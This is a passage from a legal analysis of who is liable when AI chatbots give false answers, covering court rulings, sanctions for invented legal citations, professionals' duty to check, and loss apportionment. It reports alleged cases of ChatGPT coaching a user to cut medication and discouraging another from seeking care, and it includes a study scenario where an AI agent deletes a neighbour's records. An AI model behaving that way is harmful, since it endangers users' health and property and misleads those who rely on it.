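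The court's central reason was the clinic's control over the chatbot. After the association complained, the clinic added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist", and a filter that removed the word from answers. The court took the ease of this fix as proof that the clinic had enough influence over the chatbot. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* treats that influence as the decisive factor, even if no one understands how the chatbot gets from a question to an answer.

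Using the repair as evidence might discourage repairs, much as the UKJT's view of software updates might. But the clinic had little to gain by waiting, since the false answers would have continued. The filter was also crude. It blocked the word "specialist", so the chatbot could not tell patients that other doctors, past or present, were specialists, as the clinic had advertised some of them to be.

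The court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, so it did not have to decide whether the clinic had been careless. It added that the clinic would have lost on carelessness too. Patients choosing a cosmetic surgeon would obviously ask about qualifications, so the clinic should have tested the chatbot on such questions before launch. The judges left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

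The lawyer Marian Klingebiel, whose analysis of the judgment appears in Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), concludes that whoever uses a chatbot on their site bears the risk of hallucination. Eckert expects Swiss courts to reach a similar conclusion. DLA Piper sees signs in Moffatt's case and this one that courts are "effectively" making companies strictly liable for chatbot statements on their own websites. That goes a little further than the rulings do. Rivers did make a brief finding of carelessness, and the Hamm court ordered the clinic only to stop and to reimburse €260 in costs. A patient who wanted damages would need a different claim. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision at that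 time.

Both chatbots gave wrong information about the companies that deployed them. An airline knows its refund rules and a clinic knows its doctors' titles, so each could easily have checked the chatbot's answers against its own records. The reasoning about control would be harder to apply to a deployer whose chatbot answers questions about all of tax law.

### Vicarious liability and non-delegable duties

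Under vicarious liability, employers are often liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The UKJT says that in English law this does not extend to a chatbot doing an employee's job, because vicarious liability passes on another person's liability and an AI system has none. A hospital can still be vicariously liable for a nurse who uses an AI tool carelessly.

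A non-delegable duty differs because the hospital itself owes it to the patient. The hospital can give the work to others but remains responsible for how they do it. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists other examples from the UKJT, including an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and the duties of those whose operations endanger road users. The UKJT added this analysis after its consultation. Mills & Reeve note that the draft had covered only vicarious liability.

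The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buying a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe. It could then seek a contribution from the developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective.

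It is uncertain how far this liability extends when nobody was careless. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a pupil who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson that a contractor ran for her school. It said the school authority had a duty to ensure that others do the delegated work carefully. Even a carefully built model will sometimes fabricate information, so a hospital could argue that everyone took care and that it met its duty. The table applies these rules to a hospital chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose.

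| Who was careless | The hospital's likely position in English law |
|---|---|
| A nurse who overlooked an obvious error | Vicariously liable for the nurse |
| Managers who bought an unsuitable tool | Liable for the hospital's own negligence |
| Only the developer | Liable under its non-delegable duty |
| Nobody | Unclear: the UKJT's reasoning points towards liability, the 2013 ruling against it |

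The non-delegable duty helps the patient most in the third row. Without it, they would have to sue a developer they had never dealt with and prove what it did wrong. The adviser's client cannot rely on such a duty against the legal-information company, because English courts reserve these duties for a few relationships, usually ones in which the injured party is vulnerable or dependent.

### Laws that bar blaming the AI

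California has barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*). Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024, under which companies cannot defend themselves against certain consumer protection charges by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

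The bill was a precaution, as the Senate Rules Committee found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with the defence, though its *AB 316* (2025) cites Moffatt's case as an attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges might exclude all evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The final text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* largely addresses this concern by still allowing defendants to present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

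With these exceptions, the law has only a modest effect. It does not create a new claim, and claims that require proof of carelessness still require it. A clinic in California could not argue that its chatbot gave the false titles by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable clinic would have foreseen them. A jury may find the two arguments hard to tell apart. The law probably helps most in simple cases like Moffatt's, where a customer without a lawyer no longer has to answer a theory about the legal status of software. The law also covers users, so the adviser could not answer the client's claim by arguing that the research assistant had missed the deadline on its own.

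### When the deployer could not inspect the model

Deployers that rent a model usually cannot see its training data or internal workings. This lack of access made no difference to attribution in Hamm. Under negligence, it should affect which precautions a court can expect, but a company can test a chatbot without such access.

Suppose an airline's chatbot fabricates 1% of its answers about refunds. If the airline checks the answers to 100 representative questions, it has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of seeing no fabricated answer. With 300 questions, the chance falls to about 5%. An airline that did no such testing would struggle to show reasonable care. If the chatbot fabricated 0.1% of its answers, the airline would need about 3,000 questions to reach the same 5% chance, and a small clinic could reasonably object to the expense of testing that much. The clinic could instead have its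 chatbot show fixed, approved text whenever someone asks about refunds or qualifications. Neither precaution requires knowledge of the model.

A deployer has its strongest argument that it was not at fault when the developer changes the model without telling it. If the developer updates the model overnight and the error rate jumps, the deployer's earlier tests prove little, and it may learn of the problem from its customers. Attribution would still treat the chatbot's answers as the deployer's own. Whether the deployer can recover its loss from the developer depends largely on their contract.

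### When the deployer removed the warnings

Developers often tell deployers to warn the public that answers may be wrong. A deployer may instead drop the notice and introduce the chatbot as its "benefits expert". On the UKJT's analysis, that makes it easier to treat the answers as the deployer's own statements, because the chatbot appears to have the company's authority and no notice says its answers are unreviewed. Dropping the notice also looks careless under the Hand test, since keeping it would have been almost no burden. The developer can point out that it supplied a warning and the deployer removed it.

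Causation is harder for the plaintiff to prove. A customer must show that they would have acted differently had they seen the warning, but people who see the same warning beside every answer tend to ignore it. Removing the warning may therefore be better evidence of whose statement it was than of what caused the harm.

Keeping the warning would not have guaranteed the deployer protection from liability either. An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel considers two extreme views of how far a chatbot provider's duty extends. The first looks only at the contract and the provider's fixed warnings, while the second extends the duty to harm from any answer that amounts to legal or medical advice. The article finds the first view too limited, because a human adviser who gave detailed advice for a fee could not eliminate the duty with a general disclaimer. The second view also has a problem,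 because a provider's duty would grow with whatever the model happened to generate, including answers the provider had tried to prevent.

### When a consultancy sells invented references

A consultancy that puts AI output into a report under its own name has adopted it, so the client does not have to prove whose statement it is. In July 2025 the Australian government published Deloitte's review of the computer system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

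Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version of the review appeared that October and disclosed that the team had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. A month later, journalists in Canada found false citations in a health workforce report that Deloitte had sold to the province of Newfoundland and Labrador for nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte stood by that report's conclusions.

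No court ruled on the Australian refund, so it sets no precedent, but ordinary contract law provides a basis for such refunds. A client that pays for expert work can expect reasonable skill, and a consultant who never looked up the cited judgment has probably not shown it. The amount owed is harder to determine. If the recommendations were sound, the client lost only part of the report's value. If the client had changed its penalty system because of the invented quotation, the loss could have been far larger than the fee, and much of it would have fallen on welfare recipients, who had no contract with Deloitte.

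## The duty to check: professionals and other users

Deloitte lost part of its fee over a report containing a court quotation that nobody had looked up. Lawyers who make the same mistake can lose much more, because they owe duties to the court as well as to the client, and those duties have different fault standards. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case may break one rule through carelessness alone, another only by acting in bad faith, and a third only by knowing that the case does not exist.

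### American rules on invented cases

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". This is a negligence standard, so a lawyer who sincerely believed an invented case was real but never looked it up has broken the rule. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. When a judge acts without such a request, the lawyer gets no grace period, so the federal appeals court in New York has required a finding of bad faith in that situation.

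Federal judges also have an inherent power, independent of any written rule, to punish abuse of the court process. They generally need to find bad faith before using it to penalise a lawyer, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

State authorities discipline lawyers under their own versions of the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence, whatever the lawyer believed. Rule 3.3 prohibits knowingly making a false statement of law to a court or knowingly leaving one uncorrected. The authority can infer knowledge from the circumstances, such as a letter from an opponent who could not find a case the lawyer cited.

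The association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies these duties to generative AI. It and several state opinions direct lawyers to understand a tool's abilities and limits before using it for clients. Restrepo and colleagues point out that this has weakened the excuse that a lawyer did not know AI could invent cases. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and a specialised legal tool may need less, particularly after a lawyer has had good experience with it. Less checking is sensible for summaries of a thousand contracts but riskier for citations, because a good record also leads people to stop checking. For court filings, the opinion calls for lawyers to review the citations and correct any errors.

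The association also publishes standards for choosing a penalty, which state authorities often consult. For false statements and documents in court, the penalty depends mainly on the lawyer's state of mind and the harm:

- Disbarment if the lawyer intended to deceive the court and caused or risked serious harm.
- Suspension if the lawyer knew that the material was false and did nothing about it.
- A public reprimand if the lawyer was negligent in working out whether it was false.
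- A private admonition for an isolated piece of neglect that did little or no harm.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight in August 2019. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and in 2023 his lawyers responded with a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had done the research, and Peter LoDuca had signed the brief without reading the cases.

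Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find the decisions, and Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Schwartz then went back to ChatGPT for the text instead of looking in a law library, according to the summary in the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the leading English judgment on invented citations. The lawyers filed what ChatGPT produced, and Castel called the legal analysis in it "gibberish".

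Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, so he needed to find bad faith. He found it because, after the warnings, the lawyers had avoided confirming what they had good reason to suspect and had made misleading statements to the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done when Avianca first questioned the cases. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total (the English summary says $5,000 each) and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

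In 2024 another New York judge reached the opposite result in *United States v. Cohen*. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, had gotten three invented cases from Google's chatbot Bard, and his lawyer had filed them without checking. The judge accepted that Cohen had believed the cases were real. He called the lawyer's conduct negligent but did not find bad faith and imposed no sanctions. If an opponent had asked for sanctions under Rule 11 and waited the required 21 days, the lawyer's failure to check could have been enough. The fault standard can therefore depend on who raises the issue.

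### Ayinde and the threshold for contempt

English courts have a broader set of powers, which the High Court set out in a June 2025 judgment on two cases. In one, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, cited five nonexistent cases in a claim she drafted against a London council for a man seeking temporary accommodation. When the council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases, the man's legal team replied with an email Forey had drafted, which referred to "cosmetic errors".

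The first judge, Ritchie J, found that Forey had included the cases "not caring whether they existed or not", which is close to the definition of recklessness. He ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each in wasted costs. A wasted costs order makes lawyers pay for expense their conduct has caused, and negligence is enough to justify one.

The High Court explained that contempt of court requires more: the lawyer must have known the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true. Forey denied using AI for her research, although she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The judges thought she had either deliberately invented the cases or used AI and lied about it in a signed statement. Both would be contempt, so her case met the threshold. If she had used AI, the contempt would be the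 false denial, not the citations.

The judges still chose not to start contempt proceedings, because the facts would have been hard to establish in such a hearing, Forey was very junior, and her supervisors might also have been at fault. Instead, the judges referred Forey to her regulator and the solicitor in charge of the law centre to his. He had not suspected the citations at first, but he had done too little after the council's clear letter. The paralegal was not at fault, because she had passed on every query and followed instructions.

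The other case involved far more errors but had a less serious outcome. Abid Hussain, a solicitor, filed a witness statement that relied on research by his own client, who had used AI tools. Of 45 citations put before the court in the case, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One was attributed to the same judge who would be reading it. The High Court took this as a sign that Hussain had not meant to deceive, since the attempt could not have worked. His case did not meet the threshold for contempt, but the court referred him to his regulator for failing to make basic checks.

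The table compares the main rules, starting with those that carelessness is enough to break.

| Rule | What the court or regulator must find | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Rule 1.1 (US) | Incompetent work | Discipline |
| Rule 11, on an opponent's request (US) | No reasonable inquiry | Fine or costs |
| Wasted costs (England) | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused unnecessary costs | Lawyer pays those costs |
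| Inherent power (US federal courts) | Bad faith | Fine, costs or dismissal of the case |
| Model Rule 3.3 (US) | Knowledge that the statement was false | Discipline |
| Contempt (England) | Knowledge, or no honest belief that the material was genuine | Up to two years in prison |
| Perverting the course of justice (England) | Intent to interfere with justice | Up to life in prison |

The High Court also said that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a duty to check the results against an authoritative source before using them professionally, whether in court or in advice to a client. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty. Forey could have met this duty without a paid database, because the National Archives puts court judgments online for free.

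### Recent decisions

Lawyers are still failing to check AI output. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports at least 25 cases with AI problems in 2026, including a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling.

In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), the person at fault was Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). In April 2026 she decided to continue prosecuting a child, and her written record referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*. The child's lawyers discovered in October that the case did not exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Guardian reported on 3 November that it understood the citation had come from an AI answer in an internet search. The judges did not say where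 the citation had come from.

Dhillon said she had meant to cite a real decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that her legal propositions were not in that decision either. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because the principles she had applied were not wrong in law. They indicated no further action.

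This is hard to reconcile with the High Court's view in 2025 that public criticism alone will rarely be enough. One possible explanation is that the invented case appeared in the record of a decision, and the judges had to decide only whether that decision was lawful. But the duty to check also covers professional work outside court, and a decision to prosecute a child is at least as serious as a dispute about temporary housing.

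The CPS had already admitted citing invented cases in an extradition appeal that year. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, it accepted that AI might have been the immediate source but blamed "human error in the failure to verify". The errors came to light before the hearing, but the judge described them in his ruling because, as the Law Gazette reports, similar errors could have had serious consequences in other circumstances.

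An American judge was harsher. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who used fictitious citations in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs. Being removed from a case may well hurt a lawyer more than the money, and it leaves the clients to find another lawyer.

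### Malpractice and proof of loss

None of these penalties compensates the client. The £4,000 in Forey's case went to the council, and the $5,000 in Mata's case went to the court. A client who wants compensation has to sue for malpractice, usually in negligence, and prove a loss.

Restrepo and colleagues regard the use of unchecked AI citations as evidence of breach when it causes concrete harm, such as a lost claim or extra legal expense. Often there is no such harm. Forey's client, for example, had received accommodation before the costs hearing. Mata lost his case, but Castel dismissed it because it was filed too late, and careful research would probably not have changed that. Mata would have had a better argument against his lawyers over the late filing than over the invented cases.

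The client in the deadline example can prove loss because a timely appeal would have succeeded. Suppose instead that the appeal had a 40% chance of success. In most American states the client would recover nothing, because the appeal would probably have failed anyway. English courts treat the lost chance itself as the loss and would award about 40% of the claim, or $20,000, for the same carelessness.

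The fabricated output can also come from the client, as it did in Hussain's case. The High Court found it extraordinary that a solicitor had relied on a client's legal research. Such a client could still sue the solicitor for failing to check, but the solicitor would probably argue that the client was partly to blame.

### Negligence by not using AI

Legal IT Insider reports the UKJT's view that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent member of their profession would have used it. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) also lists mistakes in using AI: choosing an unsuitable model, not investigating it properly, and failing to test it or validate its output.

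The ordinary test for negligence compares a professional with competent colleagues. If most firms came to use AI to search large sets of documents, and it reliably found evidence that human reviewers miss, a firm that still searched by hand and overlooked a decisive email could be negligent. Few professions are likely to have reached that point for tasks such as legal citations, where a conventional database already gives a reliable answer.

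A professional can satisfy both duties by using AI to search and a reliable source to confirm what it finds, though checking takes up some of the time AI saves. If AI cuts an hour of research to ten minutes and checking takes thirty, a lawyer saves twenty minutes rather than fifty.

### Doctors

Doctors have a similar duty. The UK's General Medical Council holds them responsible for every prescription they sign, so a doctor who copies a dose from a chatbot is responsible for that dose. Clyde & Co says the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, still applies to clinical negligence involving AI. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the practice.

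The test is easy to apply today to the case of the patient who received ten times the right dose. A prescriber can look up the usual range in a standard reference within a minute or two, and responsible doctors would be very unlikely to defend a failure to do so. But the test depends on what doctors do. If most of them came to trust dosing tools without looking anything up, that could become accepted practice. Courts could still reject it, because English judges have held since 1997 that a professional practice must stand up to logical analysis.

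Checking is harder when there is no reference to consult. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists saw suggested categories on a standard scale rather than chatbot text, but the results suggest that even specialists find it hard to disregard a wrong answer once they have seen it.

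A court would have to decide how much weight to give such results. If very experienced radiologists miss more than half of the errors, an individual radiologist could argue that missing one is not negligent. The patient might then have a stronger claim against the hospital for not having the radiologist record an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion.

### People who represent themselves in court

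Rule 11 also applies to people without lawyers, but judges usually expect less of them because what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. English judges have often been lenient as well. The High Court describes a Mrs Harber, who appealed against a tax penalty and cited nine false tribunal decisions that she had received from "a friend in a solicitor's office". She had not known that the public could read real decisions online for free, and a duty to check does little for people who do not know where to look.

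In another case, two people fighting the enforcement of a Danish judgment for more than €5.8 million relied on a summary of an invented ruling. The judge decided "somewhat reluctantly" not to pursue them for contempt, because a court was unlikely to be sure that they had known the ruling was fake. If the threshold had been negligence, he would not have needed to decide what they knew.

Lay litigants can still lose their case without any finding about what they knew. An appeal court in Missouri dismissed one litigant's appeal over a brief full of invented citations. An English judge also dismissed a former solicitor's challenge to his removal from the profession, in which he had cited 25 cases that did not exist. The judge thought his professional background made matters worse.

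Tribunals have also advised people on how to check AI output. One suggested that litigants tell an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure and ask it about the weaknesses of their case. The High Court doubted that such requests materially reduce the risk, and considered checking against an authoritative source the critical safeguard.

### Patients who rely on a chatbot

A patient who takes a chatbot's advice usually risks only their own health, so the legal question is contributory negligence. If the patient failed to take reasonable care of themselves, their compensation would be reduced. Stevens & Bolton report the UKJT's view that courts are more likely to find contributory negligence by commercial users than by others. Courts could still find it in a lay user's case when an AI error would obviously be serious. The UKJT's example is a driver who follows an AI system's route across soft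 tidal sands despite knowing the likely danger, and then claims the cost of recovering the car.

Medicine is less straightforward, because a patient may know that a wrong dose is dangerous but be unable to tell that a particular dose is wrong. On 27 October 2026 the New York Times reported on the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. Her family sued OpenAI the same day. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises the report and the complaint. Wan had come to see ChatGPT as a friend and in 2025 was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it. According to the lawsuit, it coached her on reducing her epilepsy medication, and she died of a seizure.

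Wan, who had been seeking a lower dose of an antidepressant, asked ChatGPT whether she could cut the pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT answered that she could, and described this as a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly allow. Several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard of the term.

OpenAI could argue that Wan had a doctor and chose not to consult them. Her family could reply that the false output was relevant to that choice because it gave her a reason to think that doctors would not object. No court has decided whether the allegations are true or whether the advice caused her death.

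Other complaints describe the same difficulty. eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports on a lawsuit by a user who had a near-fatal blood clot in the lung. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, but later dropped this advice and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) covers a complaint by the parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19 after taking a mixture of drugs that they allege ChatGPT recommended. According to the complaint, when his mother questioned whether the chatbot was always reliable, Nelson told her that it "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet.

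Courts normally measure an adult against a reasonable person, so a sincere belief that a chatbot is never wrong would not by itself excuse a user. But judges can consider what the user had seen. A person who reads a chatbot's suggested dose beside a clear warning and takes it without checking the packet has been less careful than someone whom the same system has reassured for months.

Lay users owe more to other people. Someone who posts a chatbot's false claim that a builder committed fraud has published it themselves. In the United States, the builder would ordinarily have to show that the user was negligent, for instance by not noticing that a newspaper report the chatbot cited did not exist. English defamation law is stricter because it does not generally require proof that the user was careless, although defences may apply.

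### How well people check

Some court cases suggest that a second review may not catch AI errors. A barrister reviewed the papers in Hussain's case and advised against the application, but apparently did not point out any of the false citations. Dhillon's superior confirmed her decision six days after she made it, and the invented case remained in the record. In California, after a judge told a legal team about two false citations, the lawyers removed those two but filed a new brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

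These examples cannot show how often checking fails, because a lawyer who catches an invented case before filing never appears in a judgment. Experiments avoid that problem. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, had 80 online workers judge whether claims were true. Those who read a language model's explanations were about as accurate as those who used search results, and faster, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving people both worked no better than giving them search results alone.

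Newer models would probably give fewer wrong explanations, but people might also trust them more. The finding fits what happened to Schwartz, who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real.

Rarer errors may also be harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a legal brief is a different task, and a lawyer who looks up every citation does not have to notice anything suspicious first. The result is therefore a better argument against relying on lawyers to spot citations that look wrong than against requiring them to look up every citation.

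### Whether the user is the right person to check

The strongest reason for making users check AI output is that only they know how they will use it. A developer cannot tell whether someone asking about an appeal deadline is writing a novel or filing tomorrow, whereas an adviser knows the client's case and what it is worth, and can check the official rules. The CPS effectively accepted this when it blamed its own failure to verify.

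Checking also costs little compared with the loss it can prevent. Suppose looking up the deadline takes the adviser six minutes and costs $10. If the model fabricates 1% of its deadlines and a missed deadline costs the client $50,000, the expected loss from an unchecked answer is $500. The check remains worthwhile until the fabrication rate falls to one in 5,000. If the claim were worth only $500, the expected loss would be $5, and the adviser could skip the check without being negligent under the Hand test. The High Court's duty has no exception for small claims, which is easier to justify in court than in private advice because an invented case also wastes the time of the judge and the other side.

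Professionals still have a duty to check, even if people check poorly. If a reasonable check costs $10 and misses one false deadline in ten, it still prevents $450 of the $500 loss. But the remaining $50 per question would fall on clients whose advisers had met the negligence standard, so those clients could recover only from the deployer or the developer, if from anyone.

The case for a duty to check is much weaker for lay users. Mrs Harber did not know that the reliable source existed, and most patients cannot judge a dose without asking someone else.

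## Dividing the loss when several parties are at fault

The adviser who failed to check the deadline may not be the only party at fault. A court might also find that the legal-information company should have tested its research assistant on deadlines, and that the client overlooked a letter from the tribunal stating the 30-day limit. The court then has to decide how much of the loss each party bears, and legal systems do this in very different ways.

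The fault standard determines who can bear a share of the loss. If the law holds developers liable only for what they knew, a developer who was merely careless bears none of it, and the other parties divide the whole loss.

### When one party cannot pay

Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, an injured party who was even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Only a few US states, such as Maryland, still apply this rule. Most others use comparative negligence, which reduces the award by the injured party's share of fault, though many bar the claim once that share reaches 50% or 51%. English lawyers still use the term "contributory negligence", but since 1945 a finding of it has only reduced the award.

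Other rules determine what each defendant owes. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the injured party can't recover the share of a defendant that has no money. Under joint and several liability, the injured party can collect the whole award from any one liable defendant. That defendant can then recover whatever it paid beyond its own share from the others, through a claim for contribution.

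Suppose the court finds the client 10% at fault, the legal-information company (the deployer) 30% and the adviser 60%. The adviser has no money or insurance, and nobody has sued the developer. Assume also that the deployer owed the client a duty of care, which is doubtful for a purely economic loss. The client lost $50,000, so comparative negligence limits the award to $45,000.

| Rule | Client collects | Who bears the adviser's $30,000 share |
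|---|---|---|
| Traditional contributory negligence | $0 | The client, who bears the whole loss |
| Comparative negligence and proportionate liability | $15,000 | The client |
| Comparative negligence and reallocation | $37,500 | The deployer ($22,500) and the client ($7,500) |
| Comparative negligence and joint and several liability | $45,000 | The deployer |

Reallocation is a compromise that divides an insolvent party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The deployer was three times as much at fault as the client, so it covers three times as much of the missing $30,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several American statutes and rulings that take this approach.

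Some states apply joint and several liability only above a threshold, so a few percentage points of fault can greatly change what a defendant owes. In Texas the defendant must bear more than half of the fault, so the deployer in this example would owe only $15,000. Pennsylvania's threshold is 60%. In one case there, a jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The court added the two shares because employers are liable for their employees' fault, and the 64% total made the employer liable for the whole award. If a state treated chatbots like employees, adding a chatbot's share to its deployer's could push the deployer over the threshold too.

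English law generally makes defendants who cause the same damage jointly and severally liable. The EU's new product liability directive does the same for companies, so if both the developer and the deployer are liable for the wrong dose, the patient can collect full damages from whichever has the money. Legislatures can also set the division by statute, as Colorado did in 2026 for some discrimination claims.

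### Causation through several hands

A defendant bears a share of the loss only if its carelessness helped cause it. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the breach, and several parties' breaches can meet that test. The client would have appealed in time if the developer had trained the model to abstain, the deployer had checked the cited regulation, or the adviser had looked up the rule. The law does not require a single cause, so all three can be liable if they were careless.

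Fabrication is foreseeable as a class of error, even though nobody could have predicted this particular false date. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but thinks it leaves open how to divide the fault between the parties.

The but-for test fails when several errors duplicate one another. A more cautious adviser might rely on a date only if two research tools agree. Suppose the adviser asks three tools from different companies, and all of them return "60 days". Each company can truthfully argue that its answer made no difference because the other two tools agreed, so on a strict but-for test none of them caused the loss.

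English law has a principle for such cases called "material contribution to damage". Mishcon de Reya explain that it applies when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to produce it. The client would still have to prove that each company was careless, but would then have to show only that a company's breach materially contributed to the missed deadline. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why courts could not use this approach for AI.

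Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, summarise the UKJT's illustration, in which two waste plants, one staffed by humans and the other run by AI, carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste that together push a river's pollution over a threshold. A third plant would make the example clearer, because with only two, stopping either discharge might have kept the river below the threshold, and the ordinary causation test would then be enough.

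A different problem arises if the adviser used several tools but cannot say which one supplied the false date. Mills & Reeve describe a possible answer from *Fairchild*, a case about a cancer caused by asbestos. Scientists could not identify which exposure had caused the illness, so the House of Lords accepted proof that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. The UKJT thinks courts could extend this approach to AI. They would seldom need to if someone had kept the conversation logs, which Yao would make the main evidence in disputes about AI agents. Experts could also rerun the prompts, as the UKJT suggests, but this is a poor substitute for logs because the model may answer differently and the developer may have replaced it.

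### How mock jurors shared out the blame

In many American trials, a jury sets the percentages these rules depend on, and it cannot assign a share to the AI system. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested where people put the blame they would otherwise give to the AI.

They recruited 199 Americans through an online research platform and taught them a simplified test for legal fault. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

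- A fan used AI and other software to clone an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of the recordings to fake her kidnapping.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan, along with a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers.
- An AI agent deleted a neighbour's business records while fixing a restaurant's website.

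Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and divided it again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and made a last division using an on-screen calculator. About a third learned comparative negligence and proportionate liability. For the rest, the researchers replaced one of these with a rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability, which applies to a defendant with as little as 1% of the fault.

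In the opening phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. Participants blamed it more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm. They did so in about 40% of judgments on the novel and 37% on the deleted records, compared with 16% and 10% in the other two cases. One participant gave the AI agent 65% of the fault for the deleted records and saw no reason to blame the company separately. People who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they use every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

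Three participants who judged the case of the novel each initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Kept the other parties' proportions the same | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame towards the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

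Under comparative negligence, the victim could recover up to $90,000 with the division in the top row but only $75,000 with the one in the bottom row.

The researchers measured the shift under two assumptions. If the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. If the AI's share should be spread in proportion among the remaining parties, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people came to see the victim or user as more blameworthy, because removing one of four shares makes the other three grow. It represents 26 judgments, about 7% of all those that passed the study's comprehension check. Every participant received the same information about legal personality, so there was no control group, and some of the shift may reflect second thoughts.

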